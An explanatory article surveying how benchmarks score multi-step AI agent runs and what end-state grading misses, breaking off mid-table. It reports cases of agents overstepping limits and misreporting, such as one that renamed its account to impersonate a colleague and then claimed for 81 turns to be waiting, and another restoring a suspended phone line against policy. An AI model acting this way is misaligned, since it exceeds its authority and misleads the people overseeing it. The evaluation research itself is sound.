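# How benchmarks evaluate multi-step AI agent runs, and what they leave unmeasured

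## What a multi-step run is and what a benchmark records of it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading the results, step after step. The tools may search a database, edit a file, send an email or pay out money, so an agent usually changes the systems it works on. Benchmarks are the standard way to measure how well agents do this. A benchmark supplies a set of tasks, a practice environment (such as a mock shop with a database of customers and orders) and a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. Its scores influence which models companies release and what people trust them with. An attempt can take from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that most agent benchmarks report only whether each attempt passed or failed.

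A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which consists of prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and the history so far, and the model returns text that usually contains a tool call. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result or error message to the history, and sends the updated history back to the model. The loop repeats until the agent declares the task done or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so a score reflects both. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for developers, states that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and scaffold together.

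The test harness surrounds both. It hosts the agent, records what the agent does and grades the result. Anthropic calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and the test harness an "evaluation harness", while some papers call the scaffold simply a "harness". A run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction until the attempt ends. Papers also call it a trial, an episode or a rollout.

### The log and the trajectory

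A log lists the events in a run: model outputs, tool calls and their results. Kirgis and colleagues want it to also cover the agent's inputs and the grading, including the grader's instructions and decision, because graders make mistakes too. The inputs can be hard to reconstruct afterwards because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider may each have supplied part of what the agent read.

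The trajectory is what actually happened during a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as an alternating sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ, xₙ, where x is the state of the agent and its environment at a given step, a is an action, and o is what the agent observes in return. A log normally holds the actions and observations, but only those states that someone arranged to record. Shen (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Running Agentic Workflows*, calls the log a "trace" and treats it as evidence about the trajectory, which is the object being evaluated.

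Many papers do not distinguish a run from its record. Anthropic's guide treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines the trajectory as all the messages of a run joined in order, and *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls it a sequential log. Even Wang and colleagues, who include states in their definition, equate the trajectory of their main example with its released log of 201 events. This is often harmless, but it matters when the log does not match what happened in the world, which can occur in several ways.

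A tool's reply may not show what the tool did. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which includes travel and finance tasks, a hidden variable determines whether a particular operation took effect, and the agent receives only what the tools return. The harness runs the environment and logs every state change, so the grader can have information that the agent lacks. A company whose agent calls an outside payment service may have only the service's replies.

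The reply may also be wrong or out of date. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, distinguishes between a returned record having shown that a customer's contract is over and the contract actually being over. Suppose two runs leave identical logs but the contract has ended in only one of them. A checker that reads only the log must return the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about the contract in one of them, however carefully it reads. Only an environment that records its complete true state avoids this error, and Huang notes that released collections of logs do not include that state.

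Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) built *EnvOS*, a framework for testing agents in software that changes while they work. They distinguish between the application serving a page, the model receiving it, and the model understanding it. An auditor can verify the first two from records, but has to infer understanding from what the agent does next, and that inference can be wrong.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and running times, while fewer keep the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. A system can observe a tool call directly, but someone has to deliberately record the permission with it. Even a long log can therefore fail to show whether the agent was allowed to do what it did.

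### Goal, invariants, authorised actions, budget

Judging a trajectory also requires a statement of what the task demanded. Wang and colleagues drew theirs up for a study of 95 failed runs, most of which already contained evidence against the error that sank them. They describe a task as S = (G, I, A, B):

- G is the goal, a condition on the outcome.
- I is the set of invariants, conditions that must hold throughout the run wherever they apply.
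- A is the set of actions the agent has authority to take.
- B is the budget of resources it may use up.

Task completion means only that G holds in the final state, xₙ. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action belonged to A and that every invariant in I held. A run can also end in safe termination, which means that the agent abstains or hands the matter off in a way the task allows. Neither definition of completion includes a budget, though in practice harnesses enforce one by cutting runs off.

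The main example in the same paper comes from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository over the company chat, then clone the repository and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The agent did not achieve G, because it cloned nothing. The renaming also fell outside A and was still in place when the run ended. A change to the environment beyond what the task required is a side effect, and this one was arguably worse than the failure to achieve G. A pass/fail grade for G would be the same if the agent had done nothing for 22 minutes.

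Ordinary benchmarks check whether the agent reached the goal. In their survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) describe task completion, meaning reaching a desired state or meeting set criteria, as a predominant measure of agent performance. Checking the state makes sense because an agent can tell a customer that a flight is booked, but, as Anthropic observes, what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. However, the end state reveals little about how the agent got there. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) acknowledged this limitation in *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark with a mock shop and a mock airline. The benchmark compares the final database with a reference version and looks for required facts in the agent's replies. They wrote that a full score might be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent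 could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the shop's policy, and still get full marks. They accepted this gap in exchange for a check that is fast and needs no human judgment.

### Two runs with the same ending

A small invented case makes the gap easier to see. A customer of an online shop writes in with two order numbers. The customer wants a refund of $80 for the first order, and the second order, not yet shipped, has the wrong delivery address. The shop's policy requires an identity check before any change to a customer's records, and a supervisor's approval for refunds above $100. A run that follows the rules might go like this:

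| Step | What the agent does | What it gets back | Change in the shop's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the customer for name and postcode | Both details | None |
| 2 | Checks them against the customer file | A match | None |
| 3 | Opens the first order | Delivered, $80 paid by card | None |
| 4 | Looks up the refund policy | Approval needed only above $100 | None |
| 5 | Issues the refund | Confirmation | $80 refunded on the first order |
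| 6 | Opens the second order | Not shipped, old address | None |
| 7 | Enters the correct address | Confirmation | New address on the second order |
| 8 | Reopens both orders and reports to the customer | Both as requested | None |

In a second run, the refund-first run, the agent takes the same eight steps in a different order. It already has the order numbers, so it opens the first order, looks up the refund policy and pays out the $80. It then asks for the name and postcode and runs the identity check, which succeeds. Finally, it opens the second order, corrects the address, and reports. The final state is identical to that of the compliant run: one refund of $80, one corrected address, and no other changes. A program that inspects the records after the run (an end-state check) passes both runs. A log check that only confirmed that each required tool call occurred, in any order, would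 also pass both.

In Wang and colleagues' terms, G requires that the shop has refunded $80 on the first order exactly once and that the second order has the right address. A contains the look-ups, the address change and refunds of up to $100, with larger refunds allowed only after approval. B might be thirty tool calls. The identity rule fits best under I, as the condition that no record changes until the customer has passed the check. The agent has authority to refund $80 on this order in both runs, but in the refund-first run it does so before checking the customer's identity. The customer turned out to be genuine and no money was lost, but an agent that works this way will eventually pay a stranger who has obtained an order number.

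The approval rule does not apply as long as the agent refunds $80 only once. If it sent the refund twice, the shop would pay out $160 in two refunds that each look permissible.

Published data contain real runs of this kind. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, includes a telecoms help desk whose policy forbids restoring a suspended phone line after the contract has ended. Huang examined 456 released runs in which the agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In one run, the agent looked up a suspended line, received a record showing the contract had ended, handled an overdue bill, restored the line anyway and then transferred the customer to a human colleague. The benchmark's check required only the transfer, so the run scored 1.0. A rule checker applied to the logs found the same breach in 30 runs, 22 of which the benchmark had counted as successes.

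How common such successes are depends on what counts as a violation. Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench and reported in March 2026 that between 27 and 78 per cent of the runs scored as successes involved a violation of some kind. They counted false statements to the customer as well as forbidden actions, and they used GPT-5, one of the three models under test, to judge most of the criteria. The upper figure should therefore not be read as the share of successes in which an agent took a forbidden action.

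Some newer benchmarks grade whether the agent reached the goal separately from whether its changes were authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for email, calendar and ticket tasks by examining each change the agent made, which exposes any that nobody authorised. The refund-first run is harder to grade because the agent was supposed to make the refund, so grading it requires checking what happened before the refund.

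### Five properties that Shen says benchmarks neglect

In the refund-first run, one can identify the step that broke the rule. Shen, writing in April 2026, considers agents that work for days or weeks and fail in ways that no single step reveals. In one example, an agent is told to renew a supplier contract at ten per cent below the current price with the service terms unchanged. After 47 turns, each reasonable on its own, it ends with a signed contract that is only four per cent cheaper, has weaker service terms and lacks a security certification that was added to the project documents in the second week.

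Shen argues that evaluation should ask whether state integrity survived the whole run. In a narrow sense state integrity means that the records stay correct and that every change had authorisation and happened the right number of times. Shen stretches it to cover the agent's beliefs and goals too, and names five properties that existing benchmarks neglect:

- outdated beliefs, where the agent goes on acting on something that was true when it read it;
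- interruption and resumption, where it has to stop partway and pick the work up again without repeating what it has already done;
- replanning, when conditions visibly change in the middle of the task;
- goal drift, when the user's wishes shift gradually and nobody announces it;
- handoff, when unfinished work passes to another agent or to a person.

The argument is mainly against graders that score one turn at a time. The contract example is a weaker case against end-state checks, because a program that compared the signed contract with the original instructions would catch problems with the price and the service terms. It would miss the problem with the certification unless somebody had also updated the program in the second week.

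Shen's paper is a conceptual proposal with no experiments or benchmark, so its claims about how agents fail are hypotheses. Shen surveyed the field in April 2026 and found no single benchmark that covered all five properties, though several touched on one or two. Tests of some of these properties have since appeared. In InterruptBench, introduced that same month in *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), simulated users add to, revise or withdraw a request while an agent is navigating a website. In October 2026, Kadu and colleagues used EnvOS to change a value after an agent had seen it but before the agent acted. HSC-Bench, published that month in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), tests whether a model that inherits unfinished work can recover the relevant evidence and continue consistently with what has already happened.

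## Scoring the state at the end of a run

Most benchmarks check the environment once, after the agent has stopped. Depending on the task, this check may run tests on code, compare two databases or compare two short answers, and each method misses different mistakes.

### Hidden tests on code

SWE-bench, a collection of software repairs published in 2023, set the pattern for coding benchmarks. Its creators gathered reports of bugs and missing features from public Python projects and paired each report with the change that the project's maintainers eventually made. That change includes new tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. A run goes like this:

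1. The harness gives the agent the report and the code as it stood before the repair. It holds back the maintainers' repair and their new tests.
2. The agent edits the code and stops.
3. The harness applies the agent's edits to a clean copy of the old code and adds the tests it held back.
4. It runs the tests that failed on the old code, which must now pass, and a set of tests that passed on the old code, which must still pass.

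Because the tests run the code, a repair can succeed even if it looks nothing like the maintainers' version. But a half-finished repair can pass if the tests cover only part of the problem, and a sound one can fail if they require a detail the issue report never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message. In 2024 human reviewers screened SWE-bench's tasks for these faults and kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro followed in 2025 with longer tasks. Both still score repairs by running tests.

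Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, call coding agents' performance on such benchmarks impressive, but they see a gap between passing a controlled test and safely changing software that people depend on. If the tests pass, a SWE-bench result does not show whether the agent also rewrote a module it had no reason to touch.

Terminal-Bench uses hidden tests to check the state of a whole computer. The agent works at the command line of an isolated machine, on tasks such as compiling a program, repairing a server or recovering a file. When it stops, the harness runs tests on the same machine to check whether the right files exist or the server responds. This method can assess far more kinds of work than code repair, but anything the agent changed on the machine, including software the tests rely on, can affect the result. SWE-bench reduces this risk by applying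 the agent's edits to a clean copy of the repository before testing.

### Comparing two databases

In τ-bench, each task comes with a reference solution, which is a list of tool calls that would serve the customer correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes how the benchmark's reward function, the code that computes the score, uses it:

1. It computes a hash of the database as the agent left it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any record changes.
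2. It resets the database to its starting condition.
3. It carries out the reference tool calls and computes a second hash.
4. It passes the run if the two hashes match and if certain required strings, such as a price, appear in what the agent told the customer.

In the invented shop, this check passes both the compliant run and the refund-first run because their final records are identical. It would catch a refund sent twice, even without a rule about double refunds, because the second payment would change the hash. In this respect, comparing whole databases is stricter than running hidden tests, which miss any change they don't cover. But it can also fail a run unfairly. If the agent had cancelled the unshipped order and placed it again with the right address, the customer might be happy, but the run would fail because the database would differ from the reference. The reference can also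 be wrong, as people reading logs have found in some τ-bench tasks.

The text half of the check is cruder. Chen found that it accepts a required number anywhere inside a longer string of digits. If the correct refund were 80, a reply that mentioned 180 or 800 would count as containing it.

In early 2026, Oh and colleagues tested two models on the retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, running each task once per model. Kimi-K2.5 solved 44.7 per cent of the retail tasks and 96.5 per cent of the telecom tasks, so the telecom tasks leave little room to tell better models apart. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, solved about half of each set. Kimi-K2.5 also played the customer in every run, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from runs with a different simulated customer. A third version, τ³-bench, is now also in use.

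### Matching a short answer

GAIA, also from 2023, asks questions that take several steps to answer, such as finding a document on the web, opening a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. Every question has one short answer, which can be a number, a few words or a list. The harness strips currency signs and thousands separators from numbers, ignores capital letters and punctuation in words, and compares lists item by item. Apart from these allowances, the agent's answer has to match the stored one exactly.

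Checking only the final answer is the narrowest end-state check, because it inspects none of the environment. An agent that guessed, or found the answer in a leaked copy of the benchmark, gets the same mark as one that did the research. That may be acceptable when the task is only to answer a question, but it would be a poor way to grade an agent that can also send emails or move money. Gaia2, a 2026 successor to GAIA in which the environment changes while the agent works, adds checks at intermediate points.

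### Why most benchmarks score only the ending

Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks released between February 2023 and February 2026 and sorted them by how finely they score a run.

| Level of scoring | When the benchmark scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | At every turn | 4 | API-Bank, Mind2Web |
| Milestone | At several intermediate points or events | 10 | AgentBoard, TheAgentCompany, Gaia2 |
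| Whole run | Once, at the end | 30 | SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench, τ-bench, τ²-bench, GAIA |

Oh and colleagues call the last group "trajectory-level", which is easy to misread. These benchmarks assign one score per trajectory, and most of what happened along the way need not affect it. Although 30 out of 44 is a clear majority, the survey is small and, as its compilers say, not exhaustive. It also concentrates on problem-solving ability and largely leaves out safety benchmarks, where one would expect more attention to conduct.

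Benchmarks score the end state largely because doing so takes less labour and money than judging each step. Oh and colleagues point out that a run can easily exceed a hundred steps, which makes labelling each one by hand laborious. A human may also need a couple of hours to understand a task's setup and policies before judging anything. Many researchers cannot afford to have a strong model label the steps instead. An end-state check needs one program per task, which can then grade any number of runs at almost no further cost.

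The grading is also reproducible, because a well-made program returns the same verdict whenever it reads the same state, while a human or a judge model may not. The runs themselves can be harder to reproduce. Chen could not regenerate a set of τ-bench runs, because the benchmark has no fixed random seed and the company serving the models does not offer frozen versions of them. The setup of a run can also affect the score. When Chen translated the descriptions of the shop's tools into Chinese and left the agent's other documents in English, the success rate rose by 9.6 percentage points, although the two sets of runs came from different periods.

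The best argument for scoring the end state is that it lets the agent choose its own route. Oh and colleagues observe that several actions are often valid at an intermediate step. A grader that requires one sequence will penalise an agent for sensible actions the task's author did not foresee. Hidden tests avoid this problem almost entirely, but a database comparison avoids it only when those actions lead to the expected result, as the example of the cancelled and reordered parcel shows.

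Scoring only the final state doesn't show where a failed run went wrong. Oh and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's uncertainty during a run predicts failure, but τ²-bench labels only complete runs, so they had to average the uncertainty over each run and compare it with the final result. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of their twelve results was 0.685 and two fell below 0.5. With only these labels, researchers can't tell whether the model was uncertain at the step where it made its mistake.

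### METR's time horizon

A success rate depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, therefore relates success to the time a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The agent then attempts each task in six independent runs, which a program scores. Finally METR fits a curve to the results:

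P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, and β describes how steeply the probability of success, P, falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which P is 0.8. At that length, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4, or about 1.39, so t = h × 2^(−1.39/β). An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and a β of 1 would have an 80 per cent horizon of about 46 minutes.

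In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, measured on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had given a long-run doubling time of 196 days, but that figure covers every model since GPT-2 and so averages over years of slower progress. The new tasks were needed because METR had warned since May that its existing ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

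The trend looks more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours would become about 12 or about 62. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

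The same proportional increase in human time adds more difficulty for a model at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to fit a more flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Tasks that take people about 30 minutes are barely harder for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

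According to METR, the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. At a 50 per cent horizon, an agent's chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A separate measure, pass^k, tests whether an agent succeeds on every repetition of the same task.

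A longer horizon is evidence that an agent can keep track of what it has tried and recover from some of its errors. METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem, and an agent needs both abilities to finish it. A longer horizon is much weaker evidence that the agent behaved acceptably. Two agents that succeed on the same tasks have the same horizon, even if one of them deleted files that it should have left alone and that the scoring program doesn't check. METR does use language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them. Its description of the method mentions no similar review for unauthorised changes.

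The tasks also limit what one can conclude, because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can evaluate. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when graders assessed the work as a whole. A 27-hour horizon shows that an agent can often reach a well-defined end point on hard technical work, but not that it would check a customer's identity before paying a refund.

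### When the check reads the wrong state

The argument so far assumes that the program reads the state the agent actually left. Chen's October 2026 study shows that a score can be badly wrong when the program does not.

The cause was how τ-bench builds its reference database. To compute the second hash, the reward function resets the database and runs the reference solution in it. The version Chen used did not restore the agent's database afterwards. τ-bench's own score was unaffected because the function had already computed the agent's hash. But Chen's harness scored every run separately after the session had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution, so it compared the reference with itself. An agent that changed nothing would have passed the database check.

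The study covered 4,320 runs, in which four agents each attempted 30 shop tasks with six simulated customers in two languages, repeating each combination three times. Chen corrected the scores by repeating each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database and comparing the result with the reference. There is good reason to trust the reconstruction, because all 33,402 tool replies matched the recorded ones, and the 137 runs that had hit the step limit, which the fault could not affect, kept their original database verdicts.

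The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also requires the right strings in the agent's replies, fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent.

| Agent | Archived success | Corrected success | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
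| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |
| All runs | 94.3% | 65.5% | −28.8 |

Correcting the fault changed 1,244 runs from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. The fault had helped some agents more than others, because agents that fail more often have more failures that can be wrongly scored as passes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash drops from first place to third. Its archived lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was too small to be meaningful, but after the correction it trails by 8.8 points (95 per cent interval 2.0 to 15.6). The difference between the two best Qwen models remains within the noise. Someone choosing a model from the archived table would have had no good reason to avoid DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

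Even the corrected scores may be slightly generous, since they keep the loose matching of numbers. They also come from only 30 tasks.

Users had already reported on τ-bench's public code page that computing the score altered the environment. According to one of these reports, which Chen cites, the scoring function also added the reference tool calls to the agent's recorded actions. In a public archive of 2,334 airline runs, 1,523 records ended with such additions. In 58 of the records, the complete reference solution appeared even though the agent had made no tool calls, so a reader would have credited the agent with the grader's work.

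τ²-bench avoids the contaminated database by repeating the agent's calls and the reference calls in separate, fresh environments. Repetition has its own weaknesses. Some tools return different replies at different times, so the repeated run may not match the original. A tool may also save a change and then report an error, or report the error first, and a replay that handles this wrongly can credit the agent with a state it never produced. Chen also mentions an audit of τ³-bench by Gao and Zhou, who examined 300 completed shop runs and found 24 in which the score disagreed with the recorded actions.

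Faults of this kind are fairly easy to look for if the grader is tested like other software. A run in which the agent does nothing should fail a task that requires changes, and the reference solution should pass. Scoring a run should not change the database, and the order in which runs are scored should not change the verdicts. Chen turned such rules into eight checks and tested them by fault injection, deliberately breaking the grader in 21 ways on two τ-bench domains and an artificial one. The checks caught 54 of the 57 cases in which the damage demonstrably changed the grader's behaviour. In all three domains, they missed a grader that hid its internal errors, and none of them could detect the loose matching of numbers. Chen also tried to apply the checks to a second, independently built benchmark, but failed because an outside program could not reconstruct the correct final state from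 that benchmark's logs.

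## Scoring the steps: reference paths, milestones and model judges

The refund-first run passes every end-state check because its mistake lies in the order of its steps. A grader that is to catch it has to look at the path. There are four main ways of doing this, and they need different materials:

| Method | What the grader receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reference matching | The agent's tool calls and a list of calls that would solve the task | Match or mismatch, or the share of calls that match |
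| Milestones | The log, snapshots of the environment, and lists of required and forbidden events | A score from 0 to 1 |
| Executability check | The agent's tool calls, the tools' rules and a copy of the starting environment | The position of the first invalid call |
| Model judge | The log and written criteria, sometimes also the policy, a reference solution or access to the environment | Scores or verdicts, often with the steps at fault |

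### Matching a reference path

A strict matcher passes a run only if it makes the same calls as the reference solution, with the same arguments and in the same order. If the compliant run is the reference, the matcher would rightly fail the refund-first run. It would also fail an equally good run in which the agent checked the customer's identity and then corrected the address before paying the refund. After the identity check, the three refund steps (open the order, look up the policy, pay) and the two address steps can be interleaved in ten ways, even if the order within each job stays fixed.

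A grader that ignores the order of the steps solves that problem, but it again passes the run that issues the refund before verifying identity. Anthropic's guide outlines such a grader for a refund task. It requires a call to verify identity, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation, in any order.

Listing every valid path is rarely practical. GTA, a benchmark of tool use with images and text, supplies one reference path per request. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that some of its requests have several valid paths, and judged it prohibitively expensive to write them all down.

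### Milestones and minefields

A milestone grader specifies only the events that matter. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, built 1,032 test scenarios around tools for contacts, messages, reminders and device settings. In one of them, a user wants to send a message while the device's mobile service is off. The scenario has four milestones:

1. The settings database shows mobile service switched on.
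2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the right phone number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

Each milestone has a similarity measure that scores every turn of the run from 0 to 1. The harness then looks for the pairing of milestones and turns that has the highest average similarity and keeps the milestones in the required order. Detours and failed attempts do not lower the score.

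A minefield is an event that must not happen. The final score is the milestone score, M₊, if the run's similarity to the minefields, M₋, is 0, and zero otherwise. In one scenario, GPT-4 needed the current time but had no tool for finding it, so it made up a time and passed it to a tool that calculates the difference between two times. That call was a minefield, so the run scored zero.

In the invented shop, the identity check would have to come before the refund and the address change, which could happen in either order. If all three milestones are tool calls, the refund-first run scores two thirds, because only its refund is out of order. That seems generous for paying someone before checking their identity. A minefield on the refund tool would not help, because the compliant run needs the same tool. If the refund milestone only checks whether the records contain an $80 refund, the refund-first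 run could get full marks, because the refund is still there after the identity check.

Milestones also take a lot of expert work. One specialist wrote each ToolSandbox scenario and another played the agent to test its milestones. Lu and colleagues limited the benchmark to 34 tools partly to keep this work manageable.

### Whether every call could run

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the tools' own rules instead of hand-written milestones. A prefix is an opening part of a run, such as the first call or the first two calls. A program replays the agent's calls in a copy of the environment. At each call it checks that the tool exists, the arguments are valid, any value the call refers to is available, the tool's preconditions hold, and the environment accepts the change. The first-error depth, F, is the position of the first call that fails, or T + 1 if all T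 calls in the run pass.

Suppose an agent tries to delete a contact by entering a phone number where the tool expects an internal identifier. The tool rejects the call, so the agent looks up the identifier and then deletes the contact. The task succeeds, but the first error is at step F = 1, so the share of the run completed before the first error, (F − 1)/T, is zero. An agent that looked up the identifier first would score 1.

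Scores for outcomes and scores for steps can differ widely. In one experiment, Llama-4 Maverick attempted 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of function calling, while following an unchecked plan. Only 10 runs contained no invalid call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 also succeeded. The success rate was 74 per cent, but 93 per cent of the successful runs contained at least one invalid call.

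GPT-5.4 with an unchecked plan solved 94 per cent of the BFCL tasks, but only 47 per cent of its runs were free of invalid calls. When a model checked the plan before the agent acted, the error-free share rose to 94 per cent and the success rate stayed the same. On ToolSandbox tasks, the checked plan produced more error-free runs (94 against 48 per cent) but a lower success rate (63 against 69 per cent). Checking brought no consistent benefit on the airline and shop tasks of τ³-bench. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans may go out of date there as the user responds and the records change, though they did not test this.

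An invalid call can be harmless, like the failed deletion, which changed nothing. In ToolSandbox's messaging scenario, the agent tries to send the message, reads the error, switches on mobile service and tries again. This is sensible, but a prefix check would record a failure at the first attempt to send. Early errors matter more when each call costs money or changes something permanently. The check can also be too lenient. If the refund tool does not enforce the shop's written identity rule, every call in the refund-first run is executable and the run gets a perfect score.

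### TRACE and its evidence bank

Rules about reasoning and relevance are hard to program, so many graders use a judge model. A judge that reads a long log all at once can lose track of what information the agent had at each point. Kim and colleagues designed TRACE to reduce this problem without using a reference path.

TRACE treats each step as a thought, a choice of tool, an input and an observation. After step t, it adds the tool, input and observation to an evidence bank, Eₜ. The agent's thoughts stay out of the bank, which therefore contains only what the agent did and what came back. The judge uses the bank for three scores:

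- **Efficiency.** Once the agent has reached a correct answer, the judge selects the smallest part of the bank from which the answer follows. Efficiency is the size of that part divided by the size of the whole bank. If the agent collected ten pieces of evidence and needed eight, it scores 0.8.
- **Hallucination.** At each step, the judge decides whether the thought follows from Eₜ₋₁, the evidence collected before that step. The hallucination rate is the share of steps at which it does not. A true fact from the model's memory also counts as a hallucination if it is missing from the bank.
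- **Adaptivity.** When a tool fails, the judge looks at the next step. It gives 1 if the agent acknowledges the failure and tries a sensible alternative, and 0 if it repeats the failed call or gets stuck.

In TRACE, efficiency means little waste on the path the agent chose. It does not require finding the shortest possible path, which would be extremely hard without a reference.

To test the judge, Kim and colleagues reordered GTA's reference paths into other valid paths and inserted unnecessary steps, unfounded thoughts and responses to failed tools. They knew the right label for every step because they had added the faults themselves. The table gives the percentage of labels that each model got right, first from the plain log and then with the evidence bank.

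| Judge model | Efficiency | Hallucination | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1 → 94.6 | 89.7 → 95.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 → 94.2 | 94.4 → 95.4 | 98.0 → 97.0 |
| o3-mini | 90.2 → 94.1 | 94.7 → 94.7 | 96.6 → 96.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.6 → 90.0 | 89.0 → 96.0 | 98.2 → 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 → 70.5 | 89.6 → 93.8 | 79.0 → 85.3 |

The bank helps most with efficiency, and it makes a mid-sized open model nearly as accurate as the commercial ones. TRACE also handles alternative routes well. On paths that were all correct and efficient and differed only in the order of calls, TRACE with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 98.7 out of 100. PIPA, an earlier method that scores how consistently each step follows from the last, averaged 77.3. Still, planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. Accuracy per step also overstates how good a judge is if most steps are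 clean, since the judge can then score well by rarely flagging faults.

When Kim and colleagues applied TRACE to real agents, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen-72B all had an overall accuracy of 52 or 53 per cent on GTA, but their adaptivity scores, averaged over four judges, were 0.81, 0.63 and 0.80. That difference would matter to someone choosing between them for work with unreliable tools. However, the scores depend on the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4's adaptivity as an agent ranged from 0.77 to 0.95. Scores for individual qualities can also be misleading on their own. Mistral 7B had almost no hallucinations because it tended to give up, and its overall accuracy was under 2 per cent.

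TRACE suits tasks that end in an answer. In the shop, the identity check doesn't help work out how much to refund, so a judge that applied the definition of efficiency literally would count it as waste. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present an unrelated framework for research agents, also called *TRACE*. It multiplies the correctness of the answer (0 or 1) by weighted scores for efficiency and reasoning, so every run with a wrong answer scores zero, however good its early steps were.

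### Run length

Length is the easiest property of a path to measure. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to get the software behind 51 published research papers working on a fresh machine. A hidden program then ran a small version of an experiment from each paper. All five models used the same scaffold.

| Model | Average steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 44.5 | 51.0% |
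| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.7 | 47.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.8 | 27.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 15.2 | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 21.7 | 7.8% |

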